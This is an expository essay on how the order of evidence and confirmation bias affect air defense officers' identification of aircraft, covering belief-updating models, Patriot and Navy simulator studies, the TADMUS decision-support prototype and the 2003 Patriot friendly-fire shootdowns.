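Much of this research starts from the belief-adjustment model, which Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. A person begins with some belief, called the anchor, and moves it a little after each new item. Let B be the belief that a track is hostile, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let e be the strength of the new item on the same scale. Leaving out the model's weights for how sensitive a person is to each kind of evidence, the adjustments are:

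- for an item that suggests an attacker, new B = B + (1 − B) × e
- for an item that suggests an airliner, new B = B − B × e

Contrary evidence lowers a strong belief more than a weak one. Suppose an officer starts with a belief of 0.5 that an aircraft is hostile and receives one item of strength 0.6 on each side. If the hostile item comes first, the belief rises to 0.8 and then drops to 0.32. If the airliner item comes first, it drops to 0.2 and then rises to 0.68. With a firing threshold of 0.5, the officer holds fire in the first case and fires in the second. An officer who multiplied odds would end at 0.5 in both cases if the two items had equal and opposite weight.

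In this simple version, the gap between the two final beliefs equals the product of the two strengths (here 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36), so strong conflicting evidence produces the largest order effects. The model can predict primacy when a person judges only once, after seeing all the evidence. The first item can then serve as the anchor, and a single adjustment for everything else may be too small.

Tests outside the military have often found the predicted recency effect. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports it for conflicting evidence, and the effect was larger when the items were further apart in value. Training meant to help people understand the task did not remove it. *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment* (1996) reports it in family doctors, who read about a patient with a brief neurological disturbance, a normal brain scan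 and a history of lung cancer. They thought a transient ischemic attack, a temporary loss of blood flow to the brain, was less likely when the cancer history came at the end of the case rather than the beginning. The effect appeared in both more and less experienced doctors. It also appeared in doctors who gave only one estimate, after reading everything, which suggests that they had been updating as they read.

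However, individuals can differ widely from the average. In a later experiment on belief updating, Sarnoff found that order affected only about a third of participants, who overreacted to signals that conflicted with earlier ones. If the same proportion of air defense crew members were affected, and three chosen at random handled a report in turn, there would be about a 70 percent chance that at least one of them was prone to the effect.

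### Patriot officers at Fort Bliss

Hogarth and Einhorn had studied college students, who had no professional knowledge of the task. In *Examining the effect of information sequence on Patriot air defense officers' judgments*, Adelman and Bresnick (1992) studied the same question with officers whose job was to identify aircraft. Leonard Adelman, an operations researcher at George Mason University, later ran a series of experiments with Terry Bresnick and others on the US Army's Patriot simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. A simulator lets the experimenter control when each piece of information about a track appears, while the officer uses much the same equipment as in the field.

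Adelman and Bresnick (1995) report in *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence* that, under certain conditions, the order in which the same information appeared changed how participants identified tracks and which engagement actions they took. A shift in a probability estimate may not change what an officer does. For example, an officer whose estimate that a track is hostile falls from 0.9 to 0.8 will probably fire either way. In these experiments, however, the shift was sometimes large enough to change whether an officer fired.

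The order of the evidence did not affect judgments of every track, and the direction of the effect varied. *Examining the Effect of Information Order on Expert Judgment* (Adelman, Tolcott and Bresnick, 1993) found a recency effect, in which officers gave too much weight to the latest contrary report, according to *Human Factors Influencing Decision Making* (Jacobs and Gaver, 1998), a review of research on military decisions. That fits the belief-adjustment model but is hard to reconcile with confirmation bias, which should make officers cling to their first identification and give such a report too little weight.

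Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues looked more closely at the reasoning in 1996 and found that early order effects came from overweighting prior information, while later ones came from reinterpreting the new information.

Overweighting earlier evidence and reinterpreting new evidence can produce the same wrong answer, but they differ in how further evidence affects the error. Suppose an officer puts the probability that a track is hostile at 0.8, then receives a civilian code that an airliner is four times as likely to send as a hostile aircraft. Giving the code full weight would lower his estimate to 0.5. If he overweights the earlier evidence, he may lower it only to 0.7, but a few more such codes will correct him. If he reinterprets the code as a disguise, he may stay at 0.8 or go higher, and another civilian code will not help because he already has an explanation for it.

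### Evidence that can be explained away

In *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, a talk about research with Patriot officers, Adelman says that officers give more weight to earlier information (primacy) when they can explain away the most recent item, and more weight to the most recent item (recency) when they can't. The results supported this for officers working alone and for two-person teams. Jacobs and Gaver, summarizing the 1997 paper on this work, add that people may fall back on anchoring and adjustment when they have no basis for interpreting the information. On this account, the belief-adjustment model describes how officers treat a cue they have no basis for interpreting, and they treat a cue differently when it fits into a story.

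If a crew sees an aircraft give a valid friendly reply and then leave an agreed air corridor, for example, the officers may assume that the pilot is avoiding a storm or that the aircraft is damaged, and barely change their minds about it. If the aircraft leaves the corridor before it has answered any query, the officers have less reason to assume an innocent explanation, and a later friendly reply may seem less convincing than it would have at the start. Two crews can therefore disagree about what the aircraft is, even though both know that it left the corridor and gave a friendly reply.

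Explaining evidence away can be reasonable. An officer who knew that Iranian military aircraft had used civilian codes was right to give such a code less weight, but that weight should not depend on when the code arrived. Suppose he starts with even odds that an aircraft is an attacker or an airliner, a military reply is six times as likely from an attacker, and a civilian code is four times as likely from an airliner. If he takes both at face value, he reaches a 0.6 probability of an attacker in either order. If he believes that attackers send the civilian code as often as airliners do, he ignores it and reaches 0.86 in either order. Both positions are consistent, and which is better depends on the facts about Iranian practice. But an officer who thinks of the disguise only when the code arrives second reaches 0.86 if the military reply comes first and 0.6 if the code comes first, a difference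 that no fact about Iranian practice can justify.

Adelman's rule predicts a primacy effect aboard the Vincennes. The standing order warned that a suicide craft might look normal, which gave the crew a way to explain away almost any reassuring sign that arrived after someone had announced an F-14. Such a warning may be sound intelligence and still make the first identification very hard to change. The prediction doesn't show that this happened, however, and it does little to explain why an operator would report a number that isn't on his screen.

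### Navy officers, and order that carries information

Perrin and colleagues tested active-duty US Navy officers in 2001 for order effects and framing effects. A framing effect occurs when people choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are described as losses or gains, for example as sailors killed or sailors saved. The order of the information affected the officers' judgments, but the framing did not.

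The missing framing effect suggests that some biases found in the psychology laboratory may not occur in the combat information center. One failure to find an effect doesn't prove that it never occurs, but officers working on a familiar kind of problem may know the stakes well enough that a change of wording makes no difference. The order effect is better supported, because it had already appeared among Patriot officers using different equipment.

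Perrin and colleagues also cautioned that pattern matching could explain their result. An experienced officer may compare the whole sequence of events with situations he remembers and pick the closest, rather than keep a running total of evidence. The same events in a different order can then resemble a different memory, and the officer will judge them differently even if he gives no item too much weight.

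An order effect is not always a bias, because the order of events can itself be evidence. Suppose 30 percent of attackers and 10 percent of airliners fly inside a corridor and then leave it as they near the target, while 10 percent of attackers and 30 percent of airliners stray from the corridor and then return. Both patterns contain one period inside the corridor and one outside, in opposite orders. If the aircraft is equally likely to be an attacker or an airliner at the start, an unbiased officer should put the probability of an attacker at 0.75 after seeing the first pattern and 0.25 after seeing the second.

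The order of evidence should be irrelevant only when it is an accident of reporting. An aircraft's identity does not depend on whether the crew looks up its flight plan before or after querying its transponder. The order of its maneuvers can itself be evidence, because an attacker chooses them. An experiment that shuffles the two kinds of evidence together will therefore find order effects even among officers who reason perfectly. The cleanest test would keep the aircraft's path fixed and vary only the time at which the officer learns facts that were true throughout, such as a code or a scheduled departure.

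### What happens without the danger

More recent British work used naval air defense tasks but measured different things. *Measuring Decision Accuracy and Confidence of Mock Air Defence Operators* (Adams-White, Wheatcroft and Jump, 2018) recruited 60 people at the University of Liverpool, none with experience of naval warfare. Participants watched a simulated radar screen that showed an air lane, a no-fly zone and moving tracks. For each of 30 events, they had 20 seconds to pick one of three actions and rate their confidence in it. Four specialists with long experience of naval warfare helped build the scenario and agreed on the best action for each event.

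Participants chose the best action in an average of 5.25 of the ten events with the most serious consequences and 3.55 of the ten with the least serious. Guessing would have given 3.33. Low stakes raised participants' confidence, even though their choices in those events were little better than chance. The serious and minor events had different correct answers, so the difference in scores doesn't establish that danger improves judgment. The right response to an aircraft showing hostile intent may be more obvious than the right response to a new track.

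Adams-White (2019), in *Measuring the Decision Accuracy and Decision Confidence of Air Defence Operators*, extended the method in a doctoral thesis to 300 novices and 22 experts, including active Royal Navy air defense personnel. The experiment with naval personnel reproduced the effect of criticality that she had found among novices. Confidence stayed high regardless of task load, time pressure, or audio communication. She did not vary the order of evidence, so the thesis does not test the Patriot results. If confidence stays high in nearly all conditions, a commander can infer less from an operator's certainty than it might seem. Confidence is still somewhat informative, because participants distinguished their right decisions from their wrong ones better when the stakes were high, and training in this skill improved it.

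These experiments were simulations, so a participant at Fort Bliss or Liverpool who misidentified a track might be embarrassed but could not kill anyone. The lack of real consequences affects the decision to fire more than the estimate of the probability that a track is hostile. An officer who risks neither his own ship nor an airliner may use quite a different threshold for firing than he would at sea. The experimenters also choose the share of hostile tracks, and participants may reasonably expect an attack, although most real watches pass without one.

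Even workload is hard to reproduce. Adams-White and colleagues gave one group more aircraft and more frequent decisions, but its members did not report a significantly heavier workload than the other participants.

Research on stress suggests that officers will make larger errors under fire, but it doesn't settle which kind. Jacobs and Gaver collect findings that acute, uncontrollable stress reduces working memory and lets habitual responses take over, and that anxious people may stick rigidly to the strategy they began with. Those effects would favor primacy. The same review cites evidence that time pressure narrows attention to fewer attributes and increases reliance on negative information. In a combat information center, that might mean fixing on the latest alarming report, which would look like recency. The review also includes evidence that people can perform simple, well-rehearsed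 tasks better than usual after stress, so a frightened operator might read an altitude correctly but forget the earlier readings that would show a trend. The simulator studies show that trained officers are open to order effects when they are calm, but they did not measure how large those effects become in battle.

### A model of misreading

The belief-adjustment model describes people who read each report correctly but give it the wrong weight. *First Impressions Matter*, an economics paper by Rabin and Schrag (1999), models a person who misreads the reports themselves. This misreading is closer to what the inquiry meant by scenario fulfillment, and the model lets an outsider calculate how far to trust such a person.

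Suppose a track is equally likely to be hostile or civilian at the start. Signals arrive one at a time, and each independently points to the truth with probability θ, where θ is greater than one half. The observer reads the first signal correctly and favors the identification it supports. From then on, he reads supporting signals correctly but misreads each contrary signal as a supporting one with probability q. He doesn't know he does this, so he updates by Bayes' rule, giving full weight to every signal he thinks he saw. If those signals ever balance exactly, he favors neither identification and reads the next signal correctly. He is an ideal reasoner when q = 0 and never changes his first identification when q = 1.

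Take θ = 0.8. An honest reading is four times as likely under the identification it supports as under the other, since 0.8/0.2 = 4. Now let q = 0.5 and suppose that the observer has come to believe the track is hostile. This is how often he will report each kind of signal:

| His report | If the track is hostile | If the track is civilian | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hostile" | 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9 | 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 | 1.5 in favor of hostile |
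| "Civilian" | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 4 in favor of civilian |

A supporting report from this man has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 4, because he often reports support even when the signal is contrary. A contrary report keeps its ratio of 4. He never misreads a supporting signal as contrary, and he misreads half of the contrary signals whether the track is hostile or civilian, so the ratio between the two cases doesn't change.

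Suppose an observer reports hostile, hostile, hostile, civilian, civilian. He counts three reports against two, which gives odds of 4 and a probability of 0.8 that the track is hostile. A commander who knows about the bias would multiply the odds by 4 for the first report, because the observer did not yet favor either hypothesis, and by only 1.5 for each of the next two. He would then divide by 4 for each civilian report. This gives odds of 0.56 and a probability of 0.36, so the track is more likely to be civilian. Rabin and Schrag prove that a biased observer is overconfident and that the hypothesis he favors may be more likely wrong than right.

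If the same five reports arrive with the two civilian ones first, the observer again ends at 0.8. But he starts by believing the aircraft is an airliner, so the hostile reports have to overcome that belief, or at least do not depend on a belief that it is an attacker. The second civilian report counts for 1.5, every other report counts for 4, and the corrected probability is 0.91. Three hostile reports and two civilian ones can therefore give a corrected probability of 0.36 or 0.91, depending on their order.

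In the model, an early error can also grow. If the track is an airliner and the first signal is misleading, the biased observer reads each later signal as hostile with probability 0.6, so his belief that the track is an attacker tends to strengthen even though four signals in five point to an airliner. After four more signals, he favors "hostile" about 58 percent of the time, compared with about 18 percent for an unbiased observer. The same bias gives some protection to a correct first impression. If the first signal points to an airliner, he wrongly favors "hostile" 1.7 percent of the time after four more signals, compared with 2.7 percent for the unbiased observer. Across both kinds of start, his error rate after five signals is 13 percent, and the unbiased observer's is 6 percent.

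More evidence does not always correct a mistaken observer. At θ = 0.8, if q is above 0.375, he reads most signals as support for his mistake. With q = 0.5 and unlimited signals, an observer becomes permanently and almost completely certain of the wrong identification about 9 percent of the time. Rabin and Schrag find that near certainty in a false hypothesis is possible in general. An ideal reasoner with the same signals would eventually reach the right answer.

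Nobody has measured q for an air defense crew, and 0.5 is only an illustration. A fixed value is also unrealistic if Adelman is right, because an officer should be more likely to misread signals that are easy to explain away. The model produces only primacy, so it can't explain the recency among Patriot officers or the people in Sarnoff's experiment who overreacted to conflicting signals. It does fit the officers who had settled on an identification and reinterpreted later evidence.

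In that situation, three more supporting reports from a committed observer multiply the odds by about 3.4, while a single contrary report from him reduces them by a larger factor. A commander who hears one contrary report after a string of supporting ones should therefore not dismiss it as a stray reading. He should also find out what the operator believed when he took each reading. On the Vincennes, the reports of a descent came from a man already convinced that he was watching an F-14, so they deserved much less weight than the same words from someone who had not heard that label. An observer who favors neither identification gives reports that multiply or divide the odds by 4. Replacing one of the committed observer's supporting reports with a report from this person adds more to the commander's knowledge than asking the committed observer to look again. However, the second observer must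 not have heard the identification, which is hard to arrange in a room where "F-14" is written beside the track on a large screen.

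## Displays that show the evidence against an identification

Even when everyone in the room knows the crew's label for a track, a display may help by showing the readings against that label next to those that support it. The US Navy tried this after 1988 in a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which built a prototype display and tested it with experienced officers. The officers did better in several ways with the display, but the tests did not establish that listing contrary evidence keeps a crew from firing on the wrong aircraft.

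The program was concerned with two disasters. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) names both the Vincennes and the USS Stark, whose captain held his fire against the Iraqi aircraft that hit his ship in 1987. A display that only made captains slower to fire would have reduced the risk of another Vincennes but increased the risk of another Stark.

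### The laboratory and the first results

*Decision Making Evaluation Facility for Tactical Teams* (Hutchins and Duffy, 1992) describes the simulated combat information center that the Navy set up in San Diego. Engineers converted a trainer for antisubmarine warfare into six linked consoles for the captain, the tactical action officer (who shares the main combat decisions with the captain), the air warfare coordinator, the tactical information coordinator, the identification supervisor and the electronic warfare supervisor. A control station could run 150 moving ships and aircraft at once and updated their positions every six seconds. Researchers played everyone outside the room, including foreign pilots. Unlike Fogarty's inquiry, they did not have to rely on memory for what the crew had said, because the laboratory recorded every voice channel separately.

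The program aimed to test whether trained officers show the biases psychologists had found in the laboratory, and to design displays that counteract them. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, reports that a 1993 study by Barnett, Perrin and Walrath found strong evidence of confirmation bias and three other biases among naval personnel doing air defense tasks.

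Before testing a new display, the researchers measured how officers performed with the existing ones. Six pairs, each a captain and a tactical action officer, went through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, each with 11 to 14 tracks that needed attention. Other Navy personnel filled the remaining four consoles. The average was 14 tactically significant errors, meaning errors that might cause deaths or serious political embarrassment, with a range from nine to 22. The officers carried out only half of the actions that the rules of engagement required.

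Most of the errors were omissions, such as failing to warn an aircraft or to prepare the ship's defenses. Only two were wrongful engagements, both of Mirage F-1 fighters. The researchers counted these as errors because the officers had skipped steps such as identifying or warning the aircraft, not necessarily because they should have held fire. Hutchins and colleagues attribute many of the omissions to overloaded attention and working memory.

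*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that overloaded officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, or remembered a climbing aircraft as a descending one. These errors resemble the innocent explanations for the reported descent of Flight 655, and experienced officers made them in a laboratory, without the danger of combat. The researchers also saw officers keep their first threat assessment through a whole scenario regardless of new information. A better display therefore had to address both forgetting and bias.

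### The parts of the prototype

The designers decided to show the crew reasons and let them decide. Human factors researchers distinguish a command display, which tells the user what to do, from a status display, which shows the situation that would justify the action. Officers who reviewed early versions said they wanted the raw data before deciding to fire. Hutchins and colleagues argue that an officer who sees only "engage" has to work out the reasons for that command before he can trust it.

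The version that officers tested had six main parts:

| Part | What it showed | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Track summary | One track's current readings, and the system's own assessment of it as a threat or non-threat | Readings that were hard to find and compare |
| Track history | A plot of the track's past movements, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's | Forgotten trends |
| Response manager | The earliest and latest useful moment for each planned action, and which actions were complete | Forgotten warnings and defenses |
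| Comparison to norms | Colored squares marking whether each reading fit a typical threat or non-threat | Slow matching against known types |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against an assessment, and the assumptions it needs | Commitment to one explanation |
| Priority list and alerts | The most urgent tracks, the next action for each and the latest alert | Neglect of other tracks |

The basis for assessment was the only display designed mainly for puzzling cases. Kaempf, Wolf and Miller found in 1993 that Aegis officers assessed a situation by matching it to familiar patterns 87 percent of the time and by building a new explanation 12 percent of the time.

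When an officer selected a track, the track history panel plotted its height against its distance from the ship and replayed its past movements. On the Vincennes, it would have shown a line rising from 900 feet to almost 13,000. The separate axes would also have made it harder to mistake a range for a height. The panel would not have stopped an officer from selecting the wrong track. An officer who asked for number 4474 would have seen an accurate plot of the Navy jet's flight, although its distance of more than 100 miles might have alerted him to the mistake. A later version of the prototype added an arrow that showed whether a track was climbing, level or descending.

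The basis for assessment panel laid out the case for each interpretation of a track. An officer could select "threat" or "non-threat" and read the supporting evidence, the contrary evidence and the assumptions he would have to accept. To treat a track as a threat, for instance, he might have to assume that it carried a weapon, which he could check by sending a friendly aircraft to look. The panel also showed what information was missing, which officers otherwise tend to overlook.

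Adelman found that Patriot officers discount a recent report when they can explain it away. Writing down assumptions could show them what such an explanation relies on. For Flight 655, the panel might have listed the civilian code as evidence against "threat", and "the pilot is posing as an airliner" as an assumption. The captain could still have accepted that assumption, since his orders warned of disguised attackers, but he would have had to recognize that it was an assumption.

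However, listing evidence does not weigh it. The track in the first section's worked example has a 0.045 probability of being hostile. If the list also included an "F-14" tag and a second operator's report of an F-14, both based on the same military reply, it would have three items for "threat" and two against, but the correct probability would still be 0.045. A list also cannot detect bad inputs. If the crew had entered the stray reply from Bandar Abbas as evidence about Flight 655, the list would have presented it as such.

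### Eight teams with and without the prototype

Eight expert teams tested an early version. Each team ran two scenarios with the ordinary displays alone and two with the prototype added. The researchers varied the order. All four scenarios were peacekeeping missions near a coast, with many ambiguous tracks in a short time. Observers who checked once a minute found the captains and tactical action officers using the prototype 66 percent of the time.

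At set points in each run, a researcher asked the officers which tracks concerned them most, and five independent experts judged which tracks should have concerned them. Officers using the prototype named significantly more of these critical tracks early and midway through the scenarios. There was no difference late in the scenarios, possibly because the dangerous tracks had become obvious by then. Teams with the prototype were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats.

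The number of tracks that teams warned or illuminated with fire-control radar did not change. Several experts told Morrison and colleagues that these were poor measures, because a captain with a clear picture may sensibly avoid provoking an aircraft he thinks is harmless. That is reasonable, but the result would be the same if the prototype had no effect on such decisions.

Teams with the prototype exchanged less sensor data by voice. About a fifth of all messages were attempts to clear something up, and with the prototype fewer of these concerned speed, height, IFF replies, radar emissions or a track's identity. Questions about where a track was on the map, or how it had responded to a warning, were as common as without the prototype, and the tested version didn't help with either. Who talked to whom stayed the same, and the share of messages about critical tracks rose slightly, possibly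 by chance.

Teams asked for clarification of ambiguous orders, such as ones with a wrong track number, somewhat more often, though the increase was again not statistically significant. Morrison and colleagues noticed that officers using the prototype tended to refer to tracks more precisely, and they think this encouraged the team to question vague orders. If the effect is real, it would have been useful on a ship where track number 4474 had referred to two different aircraft within a few minutes.

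These results provide little evidence about the basis for assessment itself. The researchers lacked the resources to test each part separately, and the officers mostly used the upper half of the display, while the evidence panel was in the lower half. The officers rated the panel as a substantial help when data conflicted and they had time to read it, and they thought it would help prevent attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft. But these were opinions, and Morrison and colleagues do not report how many wrongful engagements occurred with and without the tool. The largest practical gain was in timely defense, which is more relevant to the Stark's error than to the Vincennes's.

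A larger Navy test, under way in 1999, was meant to compare eight six-person teams that had both the display and special training with eight that had neither (Johnston, Paris and Smith, *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*). Only the five teams in a 1998 pilot used the display without the training, so any gain by the teams that had both would have been hard to attribute to the display.

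### Officers who see the conflict and keep the identification

Experienced Navy personnel considered the prototype's rule for ranking threats too simple, so researchers studied how officers judge a track. Liebhaber and Feher summarize this work in *Air Threat Assessment*. The participants, who had served in air defense on Aegis ships, used 18 kinds of cue in all, but typically 6 to 13 for any one aircraft. The most important were the aircraft's origin, its IFF reply, intelligence reports, height, distance from an air corridor and radar emissions.

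Officers began by assuming a type of aircraft, and they expected certain readings from that type. They checked somewhat different cues for a suspected airliner than for a suspected military aircraft. Liebhaber and Feher found no sign that officers switched to another type when a reading did not fit. Officers fitted the reading into the type they had already assumed, and in about 36 percent of such cases they gave an explanation for it. However, they were willing to change their rating of how dangerous the aircraft was, sometimes because of a single important cue.

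The evidence panel's designers hoped that officers who saw contrary evidence would consider other identifications, but the officers in these studies noticed the conflict and kept their first identification. That is not necessarily bias, because one odd reading may be too weak to overturn a well-supported identification. The studies did not compare the officers' conclusions with what the odds would justify.

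The researchers then wrote a ranking rule that imitates the officers. It checks the six main cues, and checks others only if one of the six is unexpected. Its ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced people, and it rated enemy tracks as more threatening than friendly ones. But agreement with experts is a limited test, because a rule that copies officers' habits can also copy their mistakes. An officer who finds that the computer agrees with him may also take this for independent support.

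Liebhaber and Feher recommend showing the threat rating as a graphic with the words high, medium or low, because officers felt that a number implied more precision than the judgment had. Their review of other studies suggests that graphics also help people use probabilities with less bias. In a 1988 study of Army intelligence analysts, cited by Hutchins and colleagues, Tolcott and Marvin reduced confirmation bias with displays that explicitly showed uncertainty about the positions of enemy units. Such a display shows how uncertain the current hypothesis is without supporting a different one.

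### Comparing hypotheses in a table

Intelligence analysts use a paper version of the same idea, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then scores how well each item fits each hypothesis. This exposes evidence that fits every hypothesis and so does little to distinguish between them. An unanswered radio warning, for example, would score about the same in the attacker's column and the airliner's.

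In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues tested the method with 24 employees of MITRE, a US research corporation. Half of them had worked as intelligence analysts. They investigated the 1989 gun turret explosion on the battleship USS Iowa, reading 60 pieces of evidence in four batches. After each batch, they divided 100 points among three hypotheses, which were a loading error, static electricity and sabotage. Twelve people filled in the table as they read, scoring each item from −2 to +2, while the other twelve filled it in only at the end.

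The experimenters had arranged the evidence so that the loading error and sabotage looked strong in the first half. They judged that static electricity had the best ratio of supporting to contrary evidence by the end. Both groups still gave the loading error the most points. People who used the table throughout raised static electricity from 22.9 points to 31.6, while the others lowered it from 30.2 to 28.5, but the difference was not statistically significant. Cheikes and colleagues call their evidence for anchoring weak because participants did not always agree with them about how strong each item was.

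They found clearer evidence of confirmation bias. The more confident participants were in a hypothesis, the more strongly they scored the next batch of evidence in its favor, with a combined correlation of 0.31. But they mistook contrary evidence for support, or the reverse, only 14 times in 984 opportunities. The bias affected how much weight they gave each item, whereas Rabin and Schrag's model and scenario fulfillment both involve misreading the evidence. People reading paragraphs at their desks are a weak guide to how a man reads numbers in a gun battle, but the result gives some reason to prefer the simpler explanations of the descent reported on the Vincennes.

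Across all participants, using the table did not significantly reduce the bias. It seemed to help people who had never worked as analysts, among whom the correlation was 0.19 with the table and 0.77 without it. Among former analysts, the correlation was 0.30 with the table and 0.18 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Each group had only five to seven people. Participants who used the table also scored each item immediately, while the rest scored the evidence later. Cheikes and colleagues could test the effect of this delay only in the former analysts, who had shown no benefit from the table. Some of the apparent gain among the non-analysts might therefore come from immediate scoring.

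In an earlier test in 1999, Folker found that the method helped intelligence analysts reach the correct answer on one problem but not on another. People in both experiments worked without a deadline like a captain's, and the MITRE task took about two hours.

### Training officers to question an assessment

Training can teach officers to look for contrary evidence without any change to the display. Cohen, Freeman and colleagues (1996), in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, tested a 90-minute course for US Army officers. In the first half, each officer recalled an assessment he had been sure of, and the instructor made him produce other explanations for the same facts until he recognized his assumptions. In the second half, officers practiced responding to a new report that conflicted with their assessment. They could reinterpret the report or build a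 new account of all the facts, but they were not to ignore the report.

Forty-three officers took part, and the main comparison is between 29 who received the training and eight who did not. The officers rated their agreement with an assessment of an invasion, read new information, then rated their agreement again and explained their reasons. The trained officers did not produce significantly more arguments, and their arguments were not significantly better overall. However, they made fewer remarks that neither supported nor opposed the assessment, and on one problem their ratings were closer to those of experts.

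On two problems, the training appeared to reduce a tendency to hold on to an assessment, and on two others, a tendency to abandon one too easily. In the Patriot experiments, officers had given too much weight to late reports as well as to early ones, so telling a crew only to doubt its first identification could make some errors worse. The training did not lower officers' confidence in general. But the untrained group had only eight people, so the study could easily have missed real effects, and differences that appeared on a few problems may not recur on others.

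Cohen and colleagues also say that an officer should keep questioning an identification only while he has time, an error would have serious consequences, and the situation remains unfamiliar or puzzling. When an airliner approaches a warship, the situation may be puzzling and the consequences of an error serious, but the officer may have very little time.

### Reading time, labels and reasons

More evidence on a screen takes longer to read. If one evidence list takes ten seconds, a captain with 12 tracks to watch needs two minutes to read all the lists once, and by then the early ones are out of date. The captain will probably read only the lists for tracks that already look dangerous. Doing so could help an airliner that the crew has labeled hostile, but it would do little for a ship like the Stark, where nobody considered the attacking aircraft a threat.

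A summary label saves that time, and the prototype's track summary included one, the system's assessment of threat or non-threat. But an officer who reads "threat" before the evidence gets his first identification from the software, and he may then fit later readings to it. The officers in the test asked to be able to override the system's assessments and priorities. An officer has to disagree with the label before he would override it, so this does not protect one whose opinion the label has formed.

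Showing the system's reasons beside its label lets a crew check the label, but it can also make a wrong label more convincing. If the system labels an aircraft a "threat" because of a military reply that the crew has already counted as evidence, listing the reply helps mainly if an officer then checks whether it came from that aircraft.

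## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets that the system had labeled as missiles. One was a British Tornado with a crew of two, the other a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet with one pilot, and all three men died. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, notes that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in that war. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and a battery could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. A crew following these orders could still fire on an aircraft if it mistook the aircraft for a missile.

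### The Tornado, 23 March

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent, at about 17,900 feet, when the missile hit at 02:48 local time. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. An IFF query brought no reply, and the crew fired. The rules of engagement let a battery fire in self-defense without an order from above, and the board found that the crew had complied with them. US Central Command, which ran the war, also found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

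Patriot's computer labeled missiles as hostile by their flight profile and other features. The criteria were very broad, covering the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending toward its base fit them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

One of those features was the lack of an IFF reply, so the crew's query may have added nothing to the label. The missing reply was weak evidence in any case. The battery's equipment for querying Mode 4, the encrypted military code, was working, but the Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 as a whole "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, and the British board found no firm evidence that it had answered any query during the mission. Ground crew had checked the transponder before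 engine start, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no fault.

Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power would presumably not have answered in Mode 1 either. The crew's isolation probably mattered more. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The board thought a crew with a fuller picture of the air traffic would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

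The board concluded that the crew could also have waited, and that the system would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The board estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives the time as less than 10 seconds. Hawley took part in the Army Research Laboratory's study of the shootdowns, but he mentions the figure only in passing while discussing ballistic missiles. The British board's estimate is probably the better one because the board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, and Hawley's may cover only the last part of the engagement. With a minute, the crew would have had time for a short pause or a radio call, which would hardly have been possible in ten seconds.

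### The F-16 and the Hornet

On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. *U.S. F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery in friendly fire incident* (Dewitte, 2003) reports that the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, the Patriot crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover, and the radar had misidentified the jet as an enemy. The pilot had also mistaken the battery for an enemy missile site.

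By then, Patriot units had begun to distrust automatic fire. Hawley recounts in *Patriot Wars* that they put their launchers in standby after the Tornado's loss. The software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready, which gave commanders a "second look". Pilots were also worried. Lieutenant Nathan White, who flew the Hornet, had named Patriots as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home (UPI, 2003).

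On 2 April, White's Hornet and another were near Karbala, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. According to Central Command's summary, as described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery reported a missile to its command center, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and decided that the missile was aimed at the battery and the unit it was defending. The operators grew "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". In this account, the command center then ordered the launch of two missiles.

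Hawley describes a different kind of order. The tactical director at the battalion's command center said, "Bring your launchers to ready", and meant only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know about the mode or forgot it in the rush. The two accounts are compatible if Central Command described the order by its effect. If Hawley is right, nobody deliberately decided to fire at that moment. The precaution adopted after the Tornado shootdown would also have failed because it depended on one man remembering a setting. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* also reports that the investigators found violations of standard launch procedures, but their public summary gave no details.

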